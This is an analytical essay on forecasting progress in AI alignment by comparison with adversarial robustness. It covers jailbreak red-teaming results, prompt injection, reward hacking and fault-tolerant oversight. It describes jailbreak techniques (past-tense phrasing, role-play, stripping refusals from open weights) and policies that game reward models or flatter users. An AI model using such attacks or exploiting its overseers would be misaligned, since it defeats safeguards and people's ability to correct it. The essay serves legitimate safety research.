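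How much the bias matters depends on whether people would have mentioned robustness if researchers had solved it. Suppose a forecaster thinks that either 80% or 20% of problems like those in alignment stay unsolved for twelve years, and considers the two equally likely. The forecaster then hears about one such problem that is still unsolved:

| How the forecaster came to hear of it | New probability of the pessimistic view |
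|---|---|
| Someone picked the problem at random | 80% |
| People mention solved problems half as often as unsolved ones | 73% |
| People never mention solved problems | 50%, the same as before |

Adversarial robustness probably falls somewhere between a case chosen before its outcome was known and one chosen because progress stalled. Goodfellow and other researchers chose it as a simple test problem before anyone knew how long it would take, and some of them would surely have cited an early solution as good news for AI safety. But Carlini gave his warning after ten years of slow progress, and he would have had nothing to warn about if the problem had been easy.

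Davidson's most relevant reference class was biased the other way. It contained eleven technologies that scientific fields had developed, with a median time of 75 years, and none that they had failed to develop. He lowered his estimate to allow for this, but had to use his own judgment about how much.

### What a fair sample would need

Mathematics provides a better model. Bergal's *Resolutions of mathematical conjectures over time* describes a list of conjectures mentioned on Wikipedia, with the date each was proposed and, if it has been resolved, the date of its resolution. The list also includes unsolved conjectures, which can be used with the Kaplan–Meier estimator.

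Suppose researchers solve two of ten problems after five years, which leaves 80% unsolved. Four of the remaining eight are less than ten years old, so nobody knows yet whether they will stay unsolved that long. Researchers solve one of the other four after ten years, which leaves 75% of those unsolved. The estimated share of problems still unsolved after ten years is 75% of 80%, or 60%. Averaging only the three solved problems would suggest that a typical problem takes less than seven years.

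The conjectures had a fitted half-life of 117 years, so about half were still open at that age. This implies that a given open conjecture has about a 3% chance of being solved in any five-year period. The data end in 2020, before AI began to solve famous open problems. Bergal also warns that people may remember a conjecture because it was hard, or because somebody recently solved it, so even this list isn't a random sample.

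A similar study of machine learning would have to start from a list of problems written before the outcomes were known. One candidate is *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, which Dario Amodei and five co-authors published in 2016. It lists five problems, including how to stop a system from exploiting flaws in its goal and how to keep it reliable on unfamiliar data. Other candidates are the open questions at the end of papers from a single conference.

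The researchers would need to define "solved" for each problem on the list before checking what happened, and keep the abandoned problems in the sample. They should also record how many people worked on each one, since a problem's remaining unsolved is little evidence of difficulty if nobody tried to solve it. To learn anything specific to robustness, they would have to compare problems that involve an attacker with problems that don't.

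A sample of research problems would have to be large to give a useful base rate. If researchers followed 30 problems for twelve years and nine were solved, the observed rate would be 30%, but the true rate could plausibly be between about 15% and 49%. If they split the 30 into problems with and without an attacker, the range for each group would be even wider.

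## How closely do alignment problems resemble adversarial robustness?

Progress on robustness is useful for forecasting progress on an alignment problem only if the two problems are alike in ways that affect the speed of research. Robustness on CIFAR-10 was easier in some respects, since researchers could define success in a formula, limit the attacker and score results with a program. Most alignment problems lack at least one of these advantages. But a robust classifier also had to withstand the worst allowed input, few companies would pay for one that did, and general progress in AI gave limited help. Some alignment problems may be easier in these respects.

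### Four problems compared

Jailbreaks, the phrasings that get past a chatbot's refusals, come from an outside attacker, as adversarial images do.

Oversight becomes difficult when people can't check a model's work. The main approach is scalable oversight, which *Bringing More Expertise to Bear on Alignment* (Irving, 2025) describes as using AI systems to help people supervise the training of other AI systems. In a debate, for instance, two models argue for different answers and a person judges between them.

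Interpretability researchers want to look inside a network and find, say, a hidden objective.

Reward hacking needs a longer explanation. Developers often train a chatbot with a reward model, a second network that has learned from people's ratings to predict how good an answer is. Training then adjusts the chatbot, which researchers call the policy, so that its answers get higher predicted scores. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) separates the predicted score $\hat r$ from the true usefulness $u$, which nobody observes directly. Reward hacking occurs when a policy scores highly on $\hat r$ without doing correspondingly well on $u$. A reward model leaves room for this if some policy B gets a higher score than another policy A but is less useful:

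$$\hat r(B) > \hat r(A) \quad\text{but}\quad u(B) < u(A)$$

Suppose policy A's answers are worth 7 out of 10 and are predicted to be worth 6, while policy B's are worth 3 and are predicted to be worth 9. Training that starts at A and raises the predicted score will move towards B if there is a path it can follow. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) proves that reward hacking, in the sense that such pairs of policies exist, is essentially unavoidable when the set of possible policies is large. It doesn't prove that training will reach the worse policies.

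| Feature | Jailbreaks | Oversight | Interpretability | Reward hacking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formal definition of success | No: people disagree about what is harmful | Partly: a proof is right or wrong, but most work has no such standard | No: researchers have no agreed standard for a correct explanation | Partly: the definition depends on a usefulness that nobody can observe |
| Bounded attacker | No: any text may be an attack | No: the model may give any answer or argument | Partly: a model has only indirect influence on its own weights | Partly: developers can limit how far training moves the policy |
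| Automatic test | Partly: another model can judge the replies, but makes mistakes | Partly: researchers can use tasks whose answers they know | Partly: researchers can plant faults and look for them | Partly: a program can check answers in subjects such as mathematics |
| Need for worst-case behaviour | Yes for the most dangerous requests, where one answer may be enough | Yes if training rewards the model for convincing the overseer | Less, if the model never trains against the tool | Only for answers that training can reach |
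| Commercial demand | Strong: failures are public and embarrassing | Mixed: customers want reliable work but may not notice subtle errors | Moderate: it helps developers find faults, but few customers ask for it | Strong: hacked rewards make products worse |
| Help from general progress | Mixed: models understand requests better, but attackers get better tools | Mixed: the helpers improve, but the work gets harder to check | Mixed: AI can do more of the analysis, but networks get more complex | Mixed: reward models improve, but so do the policies that exploit them |

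The entries on commercial demand are the easiest to dispute. The essay *different senses of alignment by default* discusses the view that market pressure will get enough safety work funded, and finds it more plausible where people can easily see the harm. That favours work on jailbreaks over work on oversight, because when oversight fails, a customer may never learn that an answer was wrong.

General progress could also matter more than it did for CIFAR-10. The FAR.AI talk *Will Scaling Solve Robustness?* points out that more data and computation have solved other problems that had resisted over a decade of research. *Does Robustness Improve with Scale?* (2024) found that scaling up language models clearly improved their robustness when they had adversarial training, but helped little without it. The effect of general progress may also depend on the type of failure. *A frame for thinking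 about adversarial attacks vs jailbreaks* separates cases where training never settled what the model should do from cases where an attacker exploits a flaw in how the model processes its input. Adding ordinary training data should steadily reduce failures of the first type.

A forecaster shouldn't treat these four problems as independent chances of success. FAR.AI expects that a solution to reward hacking could be adapted to solve many other robustness problems, so it warns people working on one special case to expect great difficulty.

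### The case that alignment is harder

In a position paper, Rando and colleagues argue that the problems posed by attacks on language models are harder to define, solve and evaluate than the older ones involving images. They support this with six case studies, including jailbreaks and unlearning.

Image researchers limited attackers to small changes because a large change to a picture can change the right answer. Jailbreaks have no obvious natural limit, because a harmful answer is unacceptable whatever the user typed. Attackers use role-play, very long prompts and strings of nonsense, and they can retrain the model if they have its weights. But some successful attacks don't matter, such as getting a chatbot to repeat a dangerous text that the user supplied, since the user learns nothing new.

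Finding the worst input is harder for language models than for image classifiers. Automated search was better than people at attacking image classifiers, but people still find the strongest jailbreaks. To score an attack, researchers usually ask another language model whether the reply is harmful. A defence that filters replies with a similar model can get a nearly perfect score, because the filter and the judge miss the same harmful replies. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) concludes that such judges don't measure robustness reliably.

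Unlearning shows how a problem can become harder when its goal changes. The original task, which has exact solutions, was to make a model indistinguishable from one trained without a particular example. Developers of language models now want to remove whole subjects, such as knowledge useful for biological weapons, while keeping ordinary biology. Nobody can draw a sharp line between the two or list every document that contributed to the model's knowledge of them. Even if the model no longer produces a dangerous fact, the fact may still be in its weights, and someone who retrains the model may recover it.

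Rando and colleagues also consider four opposing views:

- Research may look harder because people have moved from toy problems to real ones. They could still define toy versions, such as jailbreaks that use only a prefix of fixed length, and Rando and colleagues recommend well-defined subproblems of this kind for scientific work.
- Jailbreaks may be easier than adversarial images, because a model only has to avoid certain answers in every context. Against this, an attacker can split a harmful request into innocent-looking questions.
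- Several layers of safeguards may be enough. Rando and colleagues agree that these protect users, but complicated and secret systems prevent outsiders from testing them rigorously.
- Newer models are harder to attack. They accept that this may be true of typical attacks, but see barely any improvement against the worst ones.

The paper's title states that the field "is not making any progress", but the argument is mostly for the weaker claim that progress has become difficult to measure. Without good measurements, nobody can show whether robustness has improved or stood still. Improvement against typical attacks could also be enough to solve a problem in practice, even if it brings the field no closer to a guarantee.

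### Would better goals speed up research?

*Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (Schwinn, Scholten et al., 2025) attributes much of the slow progress on adversarial robustness to how researchers worked. It argues that they pursued higher benchmark numbers without testing defences rigorously, and that most of the resulting defences gave later researchers nothing to build on. If this is right, part of the delay came from a mistake that alignment researchers can avoid.

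Schwinn and colleagues suggest breaking the problem into parts that a simple program can score. A test might check only whether an attacker can make a model use slurs, which is much easier to detect than harm in general. They also propose training a model to keep a key secret unless the user enters a hidden phrase. Researchers then know that at least one successful input exists, so any attack that fails must have been too weak. In ordinary jailbreak tests, they can't tell whether an attack failed because it was weak or because the defence was strong. Schwinn and colleagues also want public leaderboards, and models that stay available in a fixed version so that others can repeat the tests.

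Narrow tests can miss real dangers. For example, people found that putting a harmful request in the past tense got past the refusals of most leading models, a weakness that automated attacks had not revealed. Independent researchers broke more than 50 published defences for earlier kinds of models, but large language models cost far more to run and attack, so outside checks may become rarer.

CIFAR-10 is a partial test of whether better goals help. Since 2020, robustness research on it has had a precise goal, open models, a common attack and a public leaderboard. These made false claims easier to expose, but the record robust accuracy still rose by only about two percentage points a year until 2024. Better goals would help forecasters measure a field's progress, but wouldn't necessarily speed it up.

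### Does alignment need worst-case guarantees?

Irving describes two possible worlds. In "Adversaria", capable AI systems find and exploit any gap between what people specified and what they meant, so a single weak point can be fatal. In "Basinland", training tends to settle into certain regions of behaviour. Developers who get close to a good region can combine partial methods to reach it, and can tolerate some errors. Irving says nobody knows which world we live in, and that the answer may depend on how people train and use AI. Adversarial robustness is a reasonable precedent for alignment only if we live in Adversaria.

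Some alignment researchers deliberately aim for the worst case. In *My research methodology*, Paul Christiano looks for training methods for which he can't think of any plausible story where the model ends up deceiving people and resisting correction. His worst case covers all the ways neural networks might turn out to work, rather than all the ways an attacker might alter a picture, as in CIFAR-10. A method could therefore meet his standard and still produce a model that misreads some altered photographs.

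One argument that alignment needs less than this is that a capable agent has some control over its situation, whereas a classifier has no influence over which pictures it receives. Someone who knows that they shop rashly when tired can avoid shops in the evening, and doesn't need to be able to resist every sales pitch. Similarly, an AI system that wanted to help people could avoid situations that distort its judgement, so it might react oddly to a few rare inputs and still behave well overall.

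The argument fails for a system built to get the highest possible rating from a judge. That system benefits from the judge's mistakes, so the judge has to be right about every plan the system can generate. Developers can instead try to produce a system that has the right goals, but they usually do so by training it on a judge's ratings. *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment* also points out that good average behaviour during training guarantees nothing about how the model will behave on inputs unlike those in training.

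### When training acts as the attacker

In *Reward Under Attack*, Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) tested reward models that score each step of a mathematical solution. They trained a small language model on problems from the AIME, a difficult American mathematics competition, and rewarded it only for high scores from the reward model. The scores rose above 0.9 out of 1, while fewer than 4% of the answers were correct. They attributed about 43% of the increase to style. The reward model gave nearly perfect scores to wrong solutions even though no person had tried to fool it. The low accuracy isn't surprising in itself, because a model this small would probably have failed most of these problems anyway.

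A reward model can also pass one test and fail another. Tiwari and colleagues used gradients to find up to 100 word pieces that would raise the scores of flawed solutions. With 100 of them, the average score from one small reward model rose from 0.24 to 0.95. A reward model from the Qwen family resisted completely, and its average score fell from 0.66 to 0.44. But a policy trained on Qwen's scores learned to exploit a different weakness by writing very little, because a solution with almost no content contains few errors.

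People can correct some of these mistakes during training. The reward model only has to be right about answers like those the policy currently gives, not about every possible answer. If the policy starts to exploit an error, its bad answers appear among the samples that people rate, and developers can retrain the reward model on the new ratings. A weak reward model then requires more human ratings but doesn't necessarily produce a bad policy. This defence depends on people recognising the bad answers in time, so it is weakest for work that people can't check. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* warns that the policy may exploit errors faster than people can correct them, and cites a system that learned to look as if it had grasped an object when it hadn't.

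Developers can also search for a reward model's errors in advance. *Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (2025) trains a policy to produce bad answers that score highly, then adds those answers to the reward model's training data. This made later training more stable and reduced reward hacking. *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (Beigi, Jin and colleagues, 2026) trains one model to exploit a reward model and another to detect the exploitation. A detector trained in one subject helped in others. Reward hacking carried over too, since a model that had learned to cheat on programming tasks also began to flatter users more.

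Critics doubt that adversarial training is a good route to alignment, and some regret how many papers on tiny pixel changes claimed to help AI safety. They make several objections:

- Adversarial training removes the errors that developers can find, which may leave only the ones they can't.
- Models trained against one kind of attack often remain vulnerable to others, and training may create new weaknesses while it removes old ones.
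- It makes models more capable as well as safer, and can require a lot of computation.

These objections don't rule the method out, because training against a wide enough range of attacks and a strong enough attacker might eventually produce a model that nobody can exploit. But experience with CIFAR-10 supports the critics on the second point, since the best defences there mainly resisted the kind of change they had trained on.

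### Is text easier to defend than pictures?

An attacker has fewer choices with text than with pixels, at least in short messages. Adding 20 of Llama 3's roughly 128,000 word pieces to a prompt gives about 10<sup>102</sup> options, compared with about 10<sup>3780</sup> for a CIFAR-10 picture. That difference disappears at about 740 word pieces, or roughly a page of text. The larger photographs that Salvatore and colleagues studied contain 150,528 numbers each. If each number can change by up to 4/255, the usual ImageNet limit, an attacker would need about 28,000 word pieces to have as many options, and many current chatbots accept prompts longer than that.

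Even the smallest of these numbers is far too many options to check one by one, so the search method matters more than the size of the space. Gradient-based search works poorly on text because words are discrete, so a failed text attack is weak evidence that a model is safe. Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2023) found in *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?* that the automated text attacks of the time were inadequate for testing aligned models.

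The smaller space does little to protect a reward model from being exploited during training. Tiwari and colleagues trained a policy that wrote ordinary text and learned only from the reward model's scores, not its gradients. The policy still found answers that the reward model badly overrated.

### Limiting the harm of one error

A chatbot is usually part of a larger system, in which separate programs can inspect the user's request and the model's reply and block either one. Schwinn and colleagues report strong results from such filters. They note that image classifiers had no equivalent output filter, since a label such as "cat" contains almost nothing to inspect.

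Suppose a harmful reply has to get past three filters, each of which misses one in ten harmful replies. If their mistakes are independent, one harmful reply in 1,000 gets through, and an attacker who can make 1,000 independent attempts has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. If all three filters miss the same replies, one in ten gets through, the same as with a single filter. Training a policy against all three is worse still, because it rewards any reply that gets past them all.

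Errors also differ in how much harm they do. FAR.AI imagines a reward model for a self-driving car that gives 1 point for reaching the destination and −10 for a crash. Because of a flaw, it also gives 3 points for circling the block whenever certain stickers appear on the road signs. An attacker with stickers can waste the passengers' time but can't make a crash worthwhile. Developers of such a car need a worst-case guarantee only against the crash, which is a smaller task than removing every error, but they have to know in advance which errors would be catastrophic.

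### Alignment methods that tolerate faults

FAR.AI proposes to assume that AI systems will remain vulnerable and to design alignment methods that still work. It calls this fault-tolerant alignment and distinguishes the main system from its helpers, such as reward models, overseers and interpretability tools. Its main concern is that the main system will exploit the helpers. It suggests four precautions:

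1. Keep the main system and its helpers apart. If a tool only checks the finished system, the system shouldn't be able to query it, and developers shouldn't use its results for training.
2. Use several helpers that work in different ways, so that at least one is likely to raise the alarm.
3. Optimise less. Developers can penalise the policy for moving far from the model it started as, or have the original model write several answers and keep the best one.
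4. Return the main system to an earlier version from time to time and retrain it with the improved overseer. The overseer then only has to avoid falling for the same trick twice.

These precautions address the objection about strong optimisation more directly than the other arguments do, because they reduce the optimisation pressure on the helpers. They also have drawbacks. Training a system only to imitate people gives it little incentive to exploit a helper, but limits it to roughly human performance. A developer who wants more has to optimise harder, and competition may push companies to do so. Different helpers may also share weaknesses, since an input that fools one network often fools another.

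FAR.AI rates the risk of exploitation as high for reward models and scalable oversight, where the main system trains on a helper system's judgements. It rates the risk as low to medium for interpretability and other checking tools, but that lower rating depends on how developers use them. A company is unlikely to abandon an expensive model because it failed one check, and will probably adjust the training and try again. Each new attempt gives the model another chance to pass without having improved, so a tool that started as an independent check gradually comes to need adversarial robustness too.

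## Has the same pattern appeared in language models?

The UK government's testers have found a way past the safeguards of every language model they have tried to break, much as researchers kept finding adversarial images. But the best-protected models have become much harder to break. In one comparison, the time an expert needed to break a model rose from ten minutes to seven hours. A forecaster who asks only whether the problem is solved will miss that change.

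Developers worry most about universal jailbreaks, which get past a chatbot's refusals on most of the forbidden questions in a subject. A beginner trying to make a weapon needs help with many steps and can't tell which answers are wrong.

In a prompt injection, an attacker plants instructions in a web page or other material that an AI system reads while working for a user. The system may then follow the attacker's instructions instead of the user's.

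Developers have been seriously trying to defend chatbots since about 2023, and the early results show the same pattern as image defences. When researchers re-tested published defences for language models with adaptive attacks in 2025, many did far worse than first reported.

### Anthropic's classifiers

In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) added two filters to Anthropic's chatbot Claude, one that screens requests and one that can stop a reply partway. To train the filters, they wrote a "constitution", a list in plain English of what Claude may and may not discuss, and had a language model generate examples of both. Claude may explain school chemistry, for instance, but not how to purify a restricted chemical.

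They invited 405 people to attack a prototype and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak. To earn the full amount, a tester had to get detailed answers to ten forbidden questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. About 183 people actively took part, spending an estimated 4,720 hours (the true figure could be anywhere from 3,200 to 7,400). None of their 113 reports contained answers to all ten questions with even half the detail an unprotected model gives, and none contained fully detailed answers to more than five.

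The highest-scoring reports mostly exploited the automatic grading rather than the filters, which supports Rando and colleagues' point that attacks on language models are hard to evaluate. One apparent universal jailbreak worked only because a bug let the system keep sending text after a filter had flagged it.

The prototype was too strict to use, since it refused about 44% of ordinary requests. An improved version raised Claude's refusal rate by only 0.38 percentage points and added 23.7% to the cost of running the model. It blocked more than 95% of a set of computer-generated jailbreak attempts, compared with 14% for Claude alone. But nobody had adapted those attempts to this version of the filters.

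In February 2025 Anthropic let the public attack a demonstration system with eight levels. The Decoder reports that someone passed all eight within six days, after participants had spent about 3,700 hours and sent 300,000 messages. Four people eventually passed every level, and Anthropic concluded that one of them had found a universal jailbreak.

In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) tested the older design further and then built three new systems. The first replaced the two filters with a single classifier that reads each reply together with the request. The second saved computation by having a small classifier check everything and pass only suspicious conversations to a larger one. The third reduced the computation for the first check further by using a "probe", which reads numbers the chatbot has already computed while writing its reply. The probe passed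 about 5.5% of conversations to the larger classifier.

Paid testers attacked all four systems, this time with eight forbidden questions. The researchers recorded a serious vulnerability when a single method got sufficiently detailed answers to more than five questions, and a universal jailbreak when it got such answers to all eight.

| System | Attempts | Serious holes | Universal jailbreaks | Ordinary requests refused | Computing cost (older design = 100) |
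|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older design | 695,000 | 13 | 4 | 0.073% | 100 |
| One classifier for request and reply | 226,000 | 2 | 1 | 0.038% | 150 |
| Small classifier, then larger one | 569,000 | 5 | 0 | 0.036% | 27.8 |
| Probe, then larger classifier | 198,000 | 1 | 0 | 0.050% | 3.5 |

The four universal jailbreaks for the older design took an average of 27 hours each to find. About 1,736 hours of testing on the final system revealed one serious vulnerability, which took 30 hours to find. The count of zero universal jailbreaks for the third system covers only the paid testers. Experts outside the programme did find some, using automated tools and a lot of effort.

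One hole in 198,000 attempts is not much data. At the older design's rate, testers would find 3.7 holes on average in that many attempts, but one or none about 12% of the time. The rounds are also harder to compare because the testers attacked different chatbots and Anthropic changed the questions and rewards. The evidence that the filters became cheaper is much stronger than the evidence that they became more robust.

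Even so, this differs from image recognition, where robust classifiers still make more mistakes on ordinary pictures. Anthropic cut the computation its filters needed by more than 95% and refused slightly fewer ordinary requests, with no sign that the filters had become easier to break. But it still accepted a trade-off for Claude Fable 5, a 2026 model with stronger hacking skills, setting the filters to block more harmless security questions so that fewer dangerous ones would get through.

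### How long does an expert need?

The UK AI Security Institute is a government body that tests leading AI models, often before release. In its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, the institute reported that it had found universal jailbreaks for every system whose safeguards it had tested. These jailbreaks extracted answers almost as accurate as those of a similar model without safeguards.

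The institute also records how long its experts take to find a universal jailbreak. The first row below comes from the report, and the other two come from *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025), a talk by the head of the team that does this testing.

| Comparison | Easier to break | Harder to break |
|---|---|---|
| Two leading models released six months apart, biological misuse | 10 minutes | Over 7 hours |
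| Recent models from different companies | About 30 minutes | About 5 hours |
| The same model, other harmful requests and biological misuse | About 10 minutes | About 5 hours |

The experts used an attack that was already public for the ten-minute result, but had to invent a new one for the seven-hour result. Davies says he would have been very happy if someone had predicted the seven-hour result six months earlier. He still thinks the field is "a long way from cracking it", because attackers improve whenever defenders do.

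The forty-fold rise between the two models is too little evidence for a trend. If the time had kept rising at that rate, experts would have needed about 300 hours to break a model released another six months later. Later results are far lower. In its April 2026 system card for GPT-5.5, a document describing the model's safety tests, OpenAI reports that the UK institute took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak that worked on every malicious hacking request OpenAI supplied. OpenAI then changed the safeguards, but a configuration problem prevented the institute from checking the final version.

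The six-hour result is about hacking and the seven-hour one is about biology, so the difference between them doesn't show that safeguards got worse. Other testers have reported longer searches. Gleave (2025), in *AI in 2025*, says that FAR.AI found universal jailbreaks for two leading models, Claude 4.5 Opus and OpenAI's o3, "within a week or two of testing". He doesn't say how many hours of work that took.

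Expert time may also become a less useful measure as attackers automate their work. In February 2026 the UK AI Security Institute announced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. A tool like this can take months to build but make each later attack quick, so the first attack may take far more expert time than the hundredth.

Progress has been much more limited for open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. In the talk, Davies estimates that they are about 15 times easier to break than closed models. An attacker who has the weights can cheaply remove a model's trained refusals and switch off any separate filters. The developer can't repair copies people have already downloaded.

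Language models have improved little when the attacker has full access to the model, as in the standard CIFAR-10 test for images. Most of the measured improvement is in closed models, whose developers can keep the weights secret, monitor accounts and fix holes after release, none of which is possible in the CIFAR-10 test.

### The price of an attack

Money is another way to measure an attacker's effort. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (FAR.AI, 2026) compares four leading models under the same conditions. FAR.AI built a toolkit that automatically combines known jailbreak techniques, sent the models several hundred thousand prompts, and estimated what an attacker would have to spend to find a universal jailbreak this way. A jailbreak counted as universal if it worked on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a subject.

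| Model | Estimated cost of finding a universal jailbreak |
|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | $58 for all subjects, $24 for hacking alone |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Under $300 |
| Claude Fable 5 | None found; estimated at more than $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None found; estimated at more than $14,000 |

The $14,000 is a lower limit for this toolkit, and a skilled attacker might break in for less. FAR.AI held back some attacks and says an expert attacker would find about ten times as many universal jailbreaks for some models. The comparison between models is more informative than the individual prices because all four models faced the same attacks. Prices differed more than a hundredfold between models on the market at the same time, even though developers already know how to defend against every weakness FAR.AI found.

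Developers now spend heavily on finding holes before attackers do. They have to look for every hole because an attacker needs only one. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI used the equivalent of more than 700,000 hours on an A100, an older AI chip, to search automatically for universal jailbreaks. At an assumed price of one dollar an hour, that would cost more than $700,000, or fifty times FAR.AI's lower limit for the attacker's cost.

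OpenAI's next model, GPT-6 Astra, did better on the company's own tests. OpenAI reports that it refused 91.5% of the requests in a set of hacking jailbreaks, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, an attacker with ten tries would still have a 59% chance of succeeding at least once. The refusal rate is an average over attacks OpenAI chose, so it doesn't measure how well Astra would resist a new one. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) also describes Astra as "significantly more robust" to prompt injections, but gives no figures.

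### Does longer reasoning help?

A reasoning model works through a problem in writing before it answers, and its developer can let it work for longer. In *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) tested whether longer reasoning makes a model harder to attack. They used two early OpenAI models, o1-preview and o1-mini, and gave them no extra training against the attacks.

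In some tests, the model solved arithmetic problems alongside text planted to make it give a particular wrong answer. In others, it looked up a fact on a web page that contained an attacker's instructions. For a given amount of effort, the attacker's success rate usually fell towards zero as the model reasoned for longer. This is the clearest published evidence of progress against prompt injection, but the web test used a simple attack with a single harmless goal.

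Longer reasoning helped much less with realistic harmful requests. Even people often disagree about whether an answer to such a request breaks the rules, and the attacker could usually find a version that the model was arguably right to answer. Zaremba and colleagues attribute this to unclear rules rather than a lack of robustness.

They also had forty people attack o1-preview at five reasoning levels, without telling them which level they were facing. A successful attack took 11.0 attempts on average at the lowest level, about 16 at each of the middle three, and 22.6 at the highest. Longer reasoning roughly doubled the number of attempts needed, but the attackers still produced the planned 20 successful prompts at every level.

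Two later papers limit the conclusion. *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?* (Wu, Xiang and colleagues, 2025) found similar gains in smaller open models, but longer reasoning consistently made the models less robust when the intermediate reasoning was exposed. *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) reports that extra reasoning helps most when a model is already fairly robust, for example through adversarial training, which would mean that reasoning can add to such training but not replace it.

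### Are larger models harder to break?

Greater capability hasn't been the main source of progress on robustness in language models. Davies recalls that when he entered the field, some people expected smarter models to understand a situation well enough to stop giving harmful answers. The UK institute compared models' scores on a hard science test with their resistance to attacks from a public competition. More capable models resisted attacks slightly better, but capability accounted for only about 10% of the variation in robustness (R² = 0.097). The institute attributes most of the differences between models to how much effort companies put into their defences.

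Zaremba and colleagues cite even less encouraging evidence from *Safetywashing*, where models trained with more computation tended to do worse on jailbreak tests. Larger models help more reliably when developers use them as filters to detect attacks. Sharma and colleagues trained filters of five sizes on the same data, and the larger ones consistently caught more.

The same is true of images. AdvXL, a 2024 project that Zaremba and colleagues describe, adversarially trained a classifier with about a billion weights on about five billion examples. It reached 71% robust accuracy on ImageNet at the usual limit of 4/255, 11 points above the best entry on RobustBench's leaderboard. The leaderboard therefore understates recent progress on larger images.

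### Any attack, or an affordable one?

These results measure whether any successful attack exists and how much work it takes to find one. The first has hardly changed since 2023. The UK institute found a universal jailbreak for every system it had tested up to December 2025, and for GPT-5.5 in April 2026. For the few systems where testers found none, such as the final version of Anthropic's filters, nobody has proved that none exists. Finding a successful attack now takes much more work for some models and subjects.

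A simple model shows why the two measures can diverge so much. Suppose finding a jailbreak takes $m$ hours on average, and each hour of searching has the same chance of success. The chance of finding one within $h$ hours is then

$$1 - e^{-h/m}$$

The ten minutes and seven hours from the institute's tests give two values of $m$, and Anthropic's final system gives a rough third. If testers find no universal jailbreak in 1,736 hours, a standard calculation puts $m$ above about 580 hours with 95% confidence. The table shows the chance that an attacker succeeds.

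| Total effort | Average search of 10 minutes | Average search of 7 hours | Average search of 580 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 99.8% | 13% | 0.2% |
| 100 hours | Almost 100% | Almost 100% | 16% |
| 10,000 hours | Almost 100% | Almost 100% | Almost 100% |

An attacker who gives up after an hour would almost always break the first system and almost never the third. But thousands of people attack a popular chatbot, and together they can easily spend 10,000 hours, enough to break all three. A test of whether any attack exists therefore can't distinguish between the systems. This model is crude because attackers differ in skill and learn from one another. Anthropic's paid testers may also have been less skilled than the institute's experts.

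Forecasts based only on whether a problem has been solved also miss partial progress. Chatbot jailbreaks have been an open problem for about four years, so the version of Laplace's rule that Sevilla and Erdil proposed gives a one in three chance of a solution within the next two. That estimate would be the same whether the latest jailbreak had taken ten minutes or ten months to find.

A search costing $14,000 would deter most curious teenagers but not a government, so higher costs may solve the problem in practice only against attackers with little money. Attackers can also choose which model to target. As long as one capable model costs $58 to break, better safeguards on the others give the public limited protection. A forecast that the problem will be solved by a given date could therefore be right for the best-defended model and wrong for the least-defended one.

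People also disagree about what counts as a jailbreak. In June 2026 a researcher claimed to have broken Claude Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic told SecurityWeek that he had only got the model to continue after a refusal, and that separate filters against the most dangerous uses were still working. A forecasting question about whether someone would "jailbreak" Fable 5 could have resolved yes or no if it didn't define the term.

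Anthropic has since proposed grading jailbreaks that enable hacking on a scale from 0 to 4. The grade depends on how much a jailbreak helps an attacker, how many tasks it works on, how much skill it takes to use, and how easily others could discover it. Forecasters could use a scale like this, or ask directly about effort, such as how many hours the UK institute's experts will need to find a universal jailbreak for biological misuse in the best-protected model released in 2028. An answer in hours can show partial progress, provided that the institute keeps the same definition of success and publishes the result.

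## Does research done by AI make old base rates obsolete?

A yearly base rate assumes that researchers will get about as much done each year as they did in the past. That became doubtful in 2026, when AI systems solved hundreds of open problems in mathematics and an outside evaluator estimated that one leading AI company was improving its models about twice as fast as before. Older base rates are now probably too low for problems whose answers a computer can check. The case is weaker for defences against attackers, because nobody has a quick way to confirm that a defence works.

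### What faster research does to a forecast

Suppose an open problem has a constant hazard rate of $\lambda$ per year. If research speeds up by a factor of $s$, each calendar year contains as much work as $s$ years did before. The chance of a solution within $t$ years is then

$$1 - e^{-s\lambda t}$$

and the average wait falls from $1/\lambda$ to $1/(s\lambda)$. With a hazard rate of 5% a year, the average wait is 20 years, and the chance of a solution within five years is 22%. If research goes twice as fast, the wait falls to 10 years and the chance rises to 39%. At ten times the speed, they are 2 years and 92%.

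Nobody knows the hazard rate for adversarial robustness, but forecasters who estimate the chance of a solution from the problem's history can include a factor $s$ for how much AI speeds up research. In the version of Laplace's rule that counts years, the next five years become $5s$ years of work, and in the versions that count papers, the field publishes $s$ times as many.

| Method | Chance within five years at the old speed | At twice the speed | At ten times the speed |
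|---|---|---|---|
| Years, with a flat prior | 29% | 45% | 81% |
| Papers, all counted equally | 47% | 64% | 90% |
| Papers, counted by 1% increases | 6% | 9% | 19% |

In the last row, ten times as much research only triples the chance, because each further 1% takes more papers than the one before. So two forecasters who agree on a tenfold speed-up can still disagree about whether the chance is 19% or 90%.

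Faster research would also bring forward the dates extrapolated from trend lines. If the slower CIFAR-10 trend resumed now, it would reach 90% at the end of 2037. At twice that pace it would get there in the middle of 2032, and at ten times the pace, early in 2028.

### Where extra speed doesn't help

Some problems have no solution. If $q$ is the chance that a solution exists, the formula becomes

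$$q\,(1 - e^{-s\lambda t})$$

which never exceeds $q$, however fast the research goes. FAR.AI gave a 35% chance that nobody will ever solve robustness. If that figure reflects a real impossibility, speed can't raise the chance of a solution above 65%. On CIFAR-10, the ceiling near 90% that Bartoldson and colleagues predict would put a target of 95% out of reach at any speed.

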